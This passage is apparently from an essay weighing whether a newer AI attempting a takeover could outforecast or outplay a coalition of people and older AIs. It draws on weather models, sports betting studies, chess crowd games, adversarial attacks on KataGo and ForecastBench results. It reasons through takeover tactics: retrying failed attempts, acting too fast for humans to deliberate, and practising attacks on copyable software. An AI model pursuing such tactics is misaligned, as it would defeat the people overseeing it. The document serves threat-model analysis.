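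In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states alone and instead used hindsight to correct GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from correcting the starting states. Even a correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 36.7 million in the full model, reduced the error on day ten by 71%.

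If correcting either the starting state or the model produces nearly the whole gain, we can't tell from the gain which of them caused the error. The gain might also come partly from overfitting, which means fitting chance details of one known outcome in ways that don't help predict the next. Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer limit of predictability.

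Another test kept only the changes to the starting state that improved both models' forecasts. Pangu-Weather's gain rose from 14% to 21%, while GraphCast's fell from 79% to 31%. These gains are better evidence of real errors in the starting state, although the two models may share some faults and the method still relies on hindsight.

So the two-week limit is less certain than it was, but nobody has beaten it by this method in a real forecast. That would require a better model or better knowledge of the atmosphere's present state. A newer AI might build the better model. But with the same satellite data as everyone else, it would also have to work out the true starting state from that data, and Vonich and Hakim have no way to do this in real time.

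Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, applied the argument about chaos to forecasting in general. One wrote that no AI, however intelligent, could predict the distant future of a chaotic system without perfect information about its present, so humans and AIs might have the same limit. Another added that hidden facts and bad data would stop a forecaster even before chaos did, as when polls mislead everyone about an election. Alexander replied that nobody can predict the weather six months ahead, but forecasts for six days ahead are much better than they were in 1990. Forecasters can also predict some broad features of the climate six months ahead, such as a strong El Niño. He agreed that there is a limit somewhere, but thought it unclear whether today's best forecasters are anywhere near it.

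### Football, baseball and films

In *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), Goel, Reeves and two colleagues at Yahoo measured how much sophisticated forecasts of human affairs improve on crude ones. They compared simple statistical models with betting and prediction markets, where people trade on future events and the prices act as forecasts. Their data covered more than 7,000 American football games, 19,633 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films.

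For each football game, the simplest rule gives the home team a 58% chance, whichever teams are playing. A slightly better model gives it a chance of

b + (R_A − R_B) / 2

where b is the same 58%, and R_A and R_B are the shares of their last 16 games that the home and visiting teams won. If the home team won 12 of those games and the visitors won 4, the home team's chance is 58% + 25% = 83%. The model ignores injuries, weather and everything else about the game. For baseball, the researchers used the same formula with b at 54% and each team's last 162 games.

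The simplest rule for films predicts that each will earn $8.1 million, the average for recent releases. The better model uses the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before it opens.

The table gives each method's root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. For win-or-lose forecasts, this is the square root of the Brier score.

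| What they forecast | Simplest rule | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football: final points difference | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Football: chance of a home win | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Baseball: chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films: natural logarithm of revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The football markets beat the simple model by 3% on the points difference, and the film market beat its simple model by 6%. In baseball, the difference rounds to zero. The average forecast of football fans in an online contest came within 1% of the markets. The film market's errors were still large, with a typical forecast wrong by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 2.0 for the model that used screens and searches.

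Goel and colleagues concluded that there may be rather severe limits to prediction. But their percentages compare one method with another, neither of which is a perfect forecaster. In football, the market's average squared error was still 84% as large as the simplest rule's. In film revenue it was only 12% as large, and screens and searches alone had removed almost as much error as the market did. The remaining error in football might be pure luck, or it might include patterns that nobody in 2010 could find. The researchers tested one kind of pattern by adding the teams' identities to the Las Vegas odds, but this didn't improve the forecasts, so the odds already contained that information.

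Despite the 3% figure, the simple model and the market also disagreed substantially about some individual games. If the market's probabilities were exactly right, the model's Brier score (0.47², against the market's 0.46²) implies that its forecasts were typically off by about 10 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the published errors are rounded, but an advantage anywhere near that size would be valuable to a gambler.

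Goel and colleagues thought such a difference usually wouldn't matter in politics or business, where important events are rare and a forecast is only one part of a decision. They accepted that small differences can add up in betting or high-speed trading, and noted that markets react quickly. In 1995, traders sharply lowered their estimate of Colin Powell's chances of winning the Republican nomination within minutes of hearing that he had scheduled a press conference. A newer AI with a small edge would therefore gain most where it could act quickly and often.

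Goel's (2010) blog post *Prediction Without Markets*, which shares the study's title, compared the fascination with markets to the fame of Usain Bolt. Bolt beat the last finisher in the 2008 Olympic 100 metres by only 0.34 seconds, yet few people remember the other runners. Goel advised looking at the size of a difference as well as the ranking. That is sensible for someone deciding whether to pay for a prediction market, but in a race the ranking decides who gets the medal, and some parts of a takeover attempt might resemble a race.

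### Was sport a fair test?

The study became part of a new argument in July 2026, when Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, discussed a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI will be a "normal technology" like earlier ones. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think human forecasters are already close to the limit set by irreducible uncertainty. Alexander had found no decisive refutation and considered forecasting a good test of their wider view. He expected early signs within a year and a decisive result within two.

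Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study, replied in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He thinks most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. For a match between two top teams, a forecaster can gain a little from knowing who plays at home and even less from reading the star players' social media posts, but after that the result is close to a coin toss. He expects AI forecasters to become only slightly better than the best humans.

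Alexander answered on Astral Codex Ten that people design sport to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams equal, and they put equal numbers of players on a symmetrical field. Nobody, he argued, would watch "heightball", his invented sport in which the tallest player wins. He also pointed out that the football markets' gain over the simple model, 0.4 points, was half as large as the gain from knowing both teams' records, 0.8 points. The markets' gain is therefore large relative to what forecasters had achieved so far, though tiny relative to the total error.

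Goel and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection in their 2010 study by repeating the football analysis using only games between a team with at least 9 wins in its last 16 and a team with at least 9 losses. The two markets were off by 13.0 and 13.2 points, and the simple model by 13.5, so the markets' lead was about the same as before. Alexander's explanation also fits baseball poorly, since baseball has no strict salary cap and its results were even harder to predict than football's. Film studios don't try to make revenue uncertain, yet the market's gain for films was still only 6%.

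Alexander's stronger evidence comes from Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts mainly about world affairs. In the football data, the markets had a Brier score of about 0.21 (0.46²), which is 0.04 better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Metaculus's professional forecasters beat 50% by 0.13, about three times as much, so the football results can't set the limit for geopolitical forecasting.

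However, this comparison reflects the questions more than the forecasters' skill. One of Alexander's examples of an easy question is whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month. If the true chance is 1%, anyone can say so without special skill and score 0.24 better than a guess of 50%. A large gain over guessing therefore shows that many events are predictable, but it doesn't show how much anyone could improve on the professionals.

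The professionals' own score limits how much better any forecaster could be. If they improve on 0.25 by 0.13, they score about 0.12, and no forecaster can beat them by more than that on the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025 on ForecastBench, a benchmark for human and AI forecasters, though the two scores aren't comparable because the questions differ. A perfect forecaster would also score about 0.081 if every event had a true chance of either 91% or 9%. So the superforecasters' score could come from perfect forecasts of events like these or from imperfect forecasts of events that were more certain than they realised.

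Another ForecastBench result suggests that improvement is at least difficult. On some questions, forecasters see the current market price before they answer. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. Prices may be nearly as accurate as any forecast can be, or the benchmark may have too few questions to detect a small improvement.

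Alexander also asked an AI system, Claude Code, to repeat the 2010 study with recent sports bets. It reported almost the same results, even though the markets had grown enormously. He couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the results. If they are right, sports forecasts improved little in sixteen years despite that growth, as one would expect if most of the remaining error is luck.

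### Three guesses at the ceiling

Nobody can calculate the ceiling for geopolitics, so Alexander tried to guess it from the size of past improvements. He gave these approximate reference points on Metaculus's relative scale.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Someone who answers 50% to everything | −20 |
| Average human | 0 |
| Best AI without a scaffold | 20 |
| Combined forecast of a crowd | 25 |
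| Best AI with a scaffold | 30 |
| Professional human forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team, in good conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect score | 100 |

His first anchor assumes that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as the markets in the 2010 study improved on a simple model. He converted the study's errors into Brier scores and then into points on this scale, which gave a maximum of 56. But the data come from sport and films, and he had just argued that sport leaves unusually little room for improvement, so this anchor may be too low.

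The second anchor uses Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters. If Samotsvety scores 50 and ordinary professionals score 35, another 15-point advance gives 65. The 50 relies on the team's own account of its record. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* reports a relative score of −3.259 in the 2021 season of one competition, against −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for a group of professional forecasters (lower is better). Alexander considers the team's record page something of an advertisement, because the team chooses which numbers to report. One of his reviewers suggested that Samotsvety would score about 40 in messier conditions, and the same arithmetic would then give an anchor of 45.

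The third anchor comes from chess, where the best programs can now give top humans a handicap of more than two pawns. Alexander equates this lead with three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals, and adding that to Samotsvety's own score gives him about 85. This estimate is also very sensitive to Samotsvety's score. It would be 95 if that score is 50, but only 55 if it is 40.

Alexander warned readers not to rely on the details. Some of his reference points are guesses, and he did much of the arithmetic roughly, increasingly relying on AI for it. The scale is uneven, because a rise from −20 to 0 represents more real progress than a rise from 0 to 20. He also said that AI might bring much larger or much smaller gains than past technologies did. Each anchor takes an earlier advance and assumes that the next will be the same size, so together they give a range of plausible guesses,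 not a measurement of irreducible uncertainty. Overall, Alexander put the odds at about 70–30 that AIs will go far beyond the best humans rather than level off at or slightly above them.

Even the highest anchor would not give the newer AI a 50-point lead, because the coalition's AIs would also be moving up the scale. In July, Alexander put the rate of improvement at 0.9 points a month. At that rate, an AI a year ahead would lead by about 11 points, less than the 15 points that separate the professionals from Samotsvety by the team's own accounting. The lead would shrink as the newer AI neared the ceiling, because it would have little left to gain while the older systems kept improving.

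Alexander argues that scores might understate the value of a better forecaster, because it would probably also be better at noticing questions nobody had thought to ask, such as one about the risk of a new pandemic. A low ceiling on set questions wouldn't limit this ability. Averaging wouldn't help the coalition here, because its members can't combine forecasts of an event that none of them has considered. But a coalition with many members and AIs has more chances for one of them to think of it.

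### Superhuman at almost everything else

Reeves disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan more strongly than with Alexander. Kapoor and Narayanan see chess as an exception and think humans are already close to the ceiling in many other fields, whereas Reeves thinks forecasting is the exception. He expects AI to become "wildly superhuman at most things" and treats chess, mathematics and programming as early warnings. He thinks dismissing superintelligence because of the limits of forecasting is like dismissing it because AI does no better than people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

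If Reeves is right, a low limit on how well anyone can forecast would do little to protect the coalition. An AI that predicted elections no better than its opponents could still write better software or find flaws in their computer networks. A takeover plan that relied on those skills would depend less on predicting world events, although the AI would still have to anticipate how its opponents would respond.

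Reeves also limits his claim about forecasting to the next couple of years, presuming that artificial general intelligence won't arrive before then. He writes that even a superintelligence couldn't do much better than a simple rule at predicting a match between top teams, but he allows in a footnote that his claims may not hold for an actual superintelligence.

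## Chess and Go: weaker players who combine or use machines

Board games are the best record of how well one side can predict another's moves, because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and ratings measure the gap in skill between players. In several chess games, one very strong player has faced a crowd of weaker ones, which is roughly the position of a newer AI facing a coalition.

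### Garry Kasparov against 50,000 people

In June 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each full turn lasted two days. Kasparov had 12 hours to move, four advisers had 12 hours to recommend replies, and the crowd had 18 hours to discuss them and vote. Microsoft then spent 6 hours checking the votes, and the most popular move became the crowd's reply.

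The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an online crowd in 1996, so Microsoft gave this crowd more help. The advisers were strong players aged 14 to 19, all well below Kasparov's level, and a forum let everyone else compare ideas. Many participants used chess programs, and one group split the calculations among many computers. Kasparov consulted two trainers, and he admitted after the game that he had been reading the crowd's forum.

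The crowd's strength came much more from building one shared analysis, which anyone could correct, than from averaging 50,000 opinions. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, kept a tree of possible moves and replies, and added the forum's suggestions and refutations to it. Much stronger players began sending her their ideas. On move 10 she proposed a move that appeared in no recorded game, and 53% of the voters chose it. The crowd then followed all her recommendations until move 50.

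After move 50, only seven pieces remained and the position was a draw with best play, though nobody could prove it at the time. The chess programs of 1999 handled such positions badly. Databases of perfect play existed for positions with up to five pieces, so some participants looked up the position without the crowd's two pawns and found a draw. But these databases couldn't show how the pawns changed the result. Partly because of this simplified analysis, Krush recommended giving up a pawn on move 54, and the crowd agreed. Later analysis showed that the move lost by force and that another adviser's suggestion would have held the draw. Kasparov won in October, after 62 moves.

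The crowd's computers were therefore least reliable in the position that decided the game. A coalition with older AIs could have the same problem, particularly if its members all rely on one analysis. The crowd also had trouble acting as one player. On move 58, Krush's recommendation arrived late because of an email mix-up, and a weaker move won the vote. On the next move, a deliberate blunder got the most votes, and Microsoft discarded the votes because people had stuffed the ballot.

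Kasparov said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other. The crowd came close to a draw against a player none of its advisers could have expected to match alone. It also had some luck, since later analysis suggests Kasparov missed a win on move 38.

### Magnus Carlsen against 143,000

In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, got only a draw against a larger crowd. Michigan Public (2025) reported that about 143,000 people had joined the game, which lasted six and a half weeks. They played Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. Five coaches advised the crowd. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, counted 508,000 votes over 32 moves, so on average about one player in nine voted on each move.

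On move five, 35% of the crowd's votes went to a blunder that would have lost a piece, and the sound alternative won by only 700 votes. After that the players became more organised. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, said they began looking for moves that might lose the game and for Carlsen's likely replies. Carlsen thought he had been slightly better in the opening, but he overlooked an idea on move 15 and said the crowd gave him no chances afterwards. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* also describes him as having a small early edge that he couldn't exploit.

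TarjeiJS doesn't say whether the crowd could use chess programs. By 2025, a free program on a phone played far better than Carlsen, so a draw would mean little if most voters had copied one. The vote on move five suggests many didn't, because no good program would have recommended giving away a piece.

Crowds usually do worse than this. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024, and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. A crowd also drew with Carlsen in 2002, when he was 11. Including the games against Karpov and Kasparov, the crowds had two draws and four losses. Crowd size alone doesn't explain these results, and six games are too few to identify the other causes.

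### How much is a rating gap worth?

Chess players measure differences in strength on the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Kasparov's rating in July 1999 was 2,851. Against a grandmaster rated 2,600, he was 251 points ahead, so his expected score was 0.81. The grandmaster could expect about 19 points from 100 games, mostly from draws.

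Epoch AI's formula for benchmark scores has the same shape as the Elo formula. On a benchmark with a shallow slope, a 14-point lead on Epoch's index roughly triples the odds of success, as does an Elo lead of about 195 points. But a benchmark has no opponent who adapts, so this doesn't mean that a newer AI would score 75% against last year's.

### Two amateurs and three computers

In 2005, the chess site Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which a team could include any number of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with chess programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with ratings of about 1,700 and 1,400, won using three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a team led by a grandmaster rated over 2,600. Without computers, the better of the two amateurs could have expected about half a point from 100 games against him.

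Kasparov later credited their method. They knew which program to trust in which kind of position, and they investigated the critical positions more deeply than their opponents. He concluded that weak players with machines and a good method could beat a strong computer, and even strong players who used machines less well.

This advantage depended on the programs' faults. In 2005 they still misjudged some positions, and a person who noticed could overrule them. As the programs improved, people had fewer errors to correct and were more likely to be wrong when they overruled a program. In 2017, a program playing without human guidance won a large freestyle tournament. So although a good method helped a team more than a grandmaster's skill did in 2005, the coalition can't assume that its people will always make its AIs stronger.

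### When the better program can't win

Even if people add little, having the better program may not be enough to win. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, the international federation allows chess programs. Anyone can run a strong one for hours, and the great majority of games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. A player with a somewhat better program or faster computer may find slightly better moves, but these rarely make a difference if the opponent's moves are good enough to hold the draw.

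A simple example shows why the edge shrinks. Suppose a newer program makes a losing mistake in 10 games out of 100, an older one makes a losing mistake in 20, and all the other games are draws. If they never make these mistakes in the same game, the newer program wins 20, loses 10 and scores 55%, an Elo lead of about 35 points. Now suppose both programs improve until they make a tenth as many mistakes. The newer one still makes half as many as the older one, but it wins 2 games, loses 1 and scores 50.5%, a lead of about 3 points.

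In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero played Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It scored 57%, an Elo lead of about 52 points, even though it won almost every game that wasn't drawn. Organisers of computer tournaments now often start games from positions that favour one side, and have each program play both sides, because the strongest programs would otherwise draw nearly all of their games.

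A draw in chess gives each side half a point, but if an AI attempted a takeover and nobody won, people would still be in control. The coalition's task is therefore more like holding a draw than winning. But a draw ends a chess game, whereas an AI might be able to try again after a failed takeover. If the newer AI had a 2% chance of success on each attempt and could try 50 times without being weakened or caught, it would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

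Nobody knows whether politics or war has a drawing margin, a range of mistakes that the weaker side can make without losing. Real-world strategists are also probably much further from perfect play than today's chess programs, so the stronger side's advantage, which nearly vanishes in correspondence chess, could remain large elsewhere.

### What a program can give away

Handicap games show how much extra material a weaker player needs to make up for a gap in skill. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that when programs first overtook the best humans in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough for those humans to win, and that programs can now give a handicap of 2.4 pawns. Alexander says he knows nothing about chess, but matches support the general trend. In 2016 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, by 2½–1½ in four games with different handicaps, such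 as a missing pawn. In 2020 Komodo played without a knight, which is usually worth about three pawns, and lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon. Versions of the program Leela Chess Zero have since beaten grandmasters in fast games without a knight. Their developers trained them specifically for such games, in which a program does better by making the position difficult for a weaker opponent than by assuming perfect replies.

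So intelligence can make up for a modest shortage of resources, but a player with a large enough shortage will still lose. Alexander asked Claude Fable how far the trend could go. It estimated that perfect play would be worth three to five pawns against a grandmaster. In its estimate, no AI could win without its queen unless some arrangement of pieces could exploit flaws in the human brain, as specially altered images can fool an image classifier. Alexander couldn't follow its explanation, so the estimate is weak evidence. But researchers have found flaws of this kind in the strongest Go programs.

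### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones, and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to judge positions and searches possible continuations before each move. More "visits" mean more search, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is far stronger than any human.

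Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The attacker couldn't inspect KataGo's internal numbers, but it could give KataGo's network any position and see the response. It learned only from games against KataGo, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the attacker lost almost every game at first, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

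The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attacker learned a better method, which was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

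This attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Even at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo lost 72% of a 50-game sample. More search by the attacker didn't help beyond 600 visits, so it wasn't winning by looking further ahead. It played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. By Elo's formula, a player who scores 97.3% against KataGo should be about 620 points stronger than KataGo, and so shouldn't lose to an amateur. The formula fails here because it assumes that one number describes a player's strength against every opponent.

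One of the researchers, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method himself. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, citing the Financial Times, reported that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. Wang and colleagues say that he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a Go server, and once won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional given nine extra stones would hardly ever lose. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best players, received a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026, apparently by playing ordinary Go. Knowing a specific flaw helped Pelrine far more than general skill could have.

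### Repairing the flaw

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it then won 47% of games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist it. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work, also reports how the December 2023 version performed with more search.

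| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence against rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of this training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, new attacks added to the training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
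| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers, so they don't show a steady trend. All of these attacks used some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't use the ring, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. That attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

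The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for instance, another newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Finding new attacks in that experiment also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But a defence against one form of the ring often failed against another, even when a person would have found both equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to exploit it.

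These results favour whichever side can practise against a copy of the other's system, which would probably be the newer AI. The coalition might still find some of the newer AI's flaws by studying earlier models from the same company. Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. People who adapted the method themselves did much better, and Pelrine beat Leela Zero even when the program searched 100,000 positions per move.

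The people in the coalition could matter more here than freestyle chess suggests. Someone who can't improve KataGo's ordinary moves can still see that a ring of stones is in danger, and ordinary players can easily learn to defend it. An amateur who could overrule KataGo would probably have stopped this attack. Human oversight wouldn't help against a flaw that people share with the program, or one that they notice too late.

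### What a game leaves out

Barak and Edelman consider the real world less predictable than chess or even poker. One reason is hidden information, since chess players see every piece. Only the crowd's thinking was hidden from Kasparov, until he read its forum. A newer AI might know far less about its opponents than he did, or far more if it could read their messages. But hidden information doesn't by itself protect the weaker side. The program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player poker in 2017, partly by mixing its bets so that they couldn't work out its cards.

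In a real contest, the coalition would also start with nearly all of the money, factories, soldiers and computers, which may handicap the AI much more than starting a chess game without a knight. But military power can't be measured in chess pieces, and a side in the real world can gain resources during the contest by stealing money or winning allies. It can also act without waiting for its turn. Both crowds had many hours for a typical move and would have played far worse with one minute. An AI that acted quickly could deny the coalition time to discuss its replies.

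Outside a game, neither side can start over. The Go attacker lost many training games without consequence, and its opponent never changed during them. A newer AI could practise some parts of a plan in the same way, such as breaking into software that it can copy. It could not practise the parts that depend on a government, an electorate or an army, because it would have no copy of them, and a failed first attempt would warn its opponents before the second.

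## AI forecasters against the best human forecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that, in geopolitical forecasting, AI would not meaningfully outperform a team of trained humans with simple automated tools. Such a team is a small coalition of humans and tools, so if the prediction is right, the newer AI would have little or no edge in forecasting events that neither side controls. By December 2026, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with professional forecasters, but nobody had shown that they were clearly ahead.

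### Why expect a tie?

Narayanan and Kapoor think machines beat people at chess because people calculate slowly, and that speed matters little in most other work. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the rest. They also argue that people have always extended their abilities with tools, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. They think people are already close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. They conclude that people will find it much easier to keep control of AI systems if those systems won't be much more capable than people with AI assistance.

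They admit that their prediction is imprecise, because they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. The allowance could decide the result. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a standard recalibration formula, which corrects forecasts that are systematically too bold or too timid, improved AI forecasters' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The formula would surely count as a simple automated tool, and if it helped people as much, it might turn a narrow loss to an AI into a tie.

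In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues replied that they accepted some error is irreducible but saw no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. They wrote that there isn't a single human level, because the best forecaster in a city of a million will beat the best in a village of a hundred. They suggested that someone looking for the limit would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without special tools in 2020. Evolution never selected people for forecasting accuracy, so it would be odd if they had reached the limit.

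This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces a limit, but we can't infer from it how much room for improvement remains. Kokotajlo and his colleagues conceded that there may not be much, and that forecasting was a well-chosen example. Some of the advances they list were better teams and tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor allow the humans to have.

### A race against forecasts from 2024

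The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. For each market question, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their deadline.

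The AIs and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the Institute has to adjust their scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's:

(f − o)² − (m − o)²

Here f is the forecast, m is the market price on the day of the deadline, and o is the outcome, 1 or 0. A forecaster who says 80% when the price is 70% scores 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05 if the event happens. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

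The comparison relies on a single small, old set of human forecasts. According to *The copier line*, 39 superforecasters made these forecasts in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. On those questions, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100, which gives an adjusted score of −0.017. AI systems have answered up to 3,076 market questions, but none from the superforecasters' set.

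In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named several systems whose accuracy was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards what is irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The corresponding figures were 16% and 15% for two systems from xAI and 14% for one from Google DeepMind.

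Failing to find a difference doesn't mean there is none. The Institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and it warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. This is unsurprising, since those questions mostly reward looking up numbers and working out how often something has happened. Market questions more often require judgment about unusual events. In July, Cassi's system became the first from a named company to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. *The copier line* reports adjusted scores, where lower is better, of −0.022 for Cassi's system (95% confidence interval −0.040 to −0.006) and −0.017 for the superforecasters (−0.035 to −0.002). The lead of 0.005 is much smaller than the width of either interval. Cassi's system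 has probably also been somewhat lucky, since it is the best of several hundred entries.

The Institute now publishes scores as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B) for a Brier score of B. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The scores on market questions in August 2026 were as follows:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
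|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| The Institute's own simple AI forecasters, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same AI forecasters, with the market price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the price improved the simple AI forecasters' results by about 16 points, and they would have done even better by copying it. So these AIs depended heavily on a forecast that other people had made. If the newer AI relied as heavily on the coalition's public forecasts, the coalition could weaken it by no longer publishing them. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

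In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim of parity. It objected that superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, whereas in 2024 they worked largely alone and revised little. It also complained that some market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really dataset questions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected instead that comparing one AI with the median of a crowd was unfair to the AI. Both criticisms of the human side are reasonable, because a median of 39 people is usually better than one superforecaster and probably worse than a good team whose members talk to each other.

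Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. But moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by less than 0.01, so it takes many such successes to show an edge over the market.

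The Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. Metaculus already collects new human forecasts for each of its comparisons.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February to host comparisons it had been running since 2024. In one part, Metaculus gives ordinary AI models the same prompt and ranks them against people. In another, developers enter bots, which are AI forecasters with whatever scaffold the developer chooses. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their past accuracy and clear reasoning, answer some of the same questions.

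Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how this worked between January and April 2026. The bots answered 297 scored questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices, and Metaculus drew 99 of these at random for the professionals to answer too. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said. Metaculus formed the bot team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that no bot could be picked because of luck on the 99 shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

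If the event happens, the bot team scores

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the bot team's probability and h is the professionals'. If the event doesn't happen, b and h are the probabilities that it wouldn't. Suppose the bots say 60%, the professionals say 66%, and the event happens. The bots score −9.5. When the teams are close, the score is roughly the percentage by which the bots' probability for the actual outcome exceeds the professionals'.

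| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
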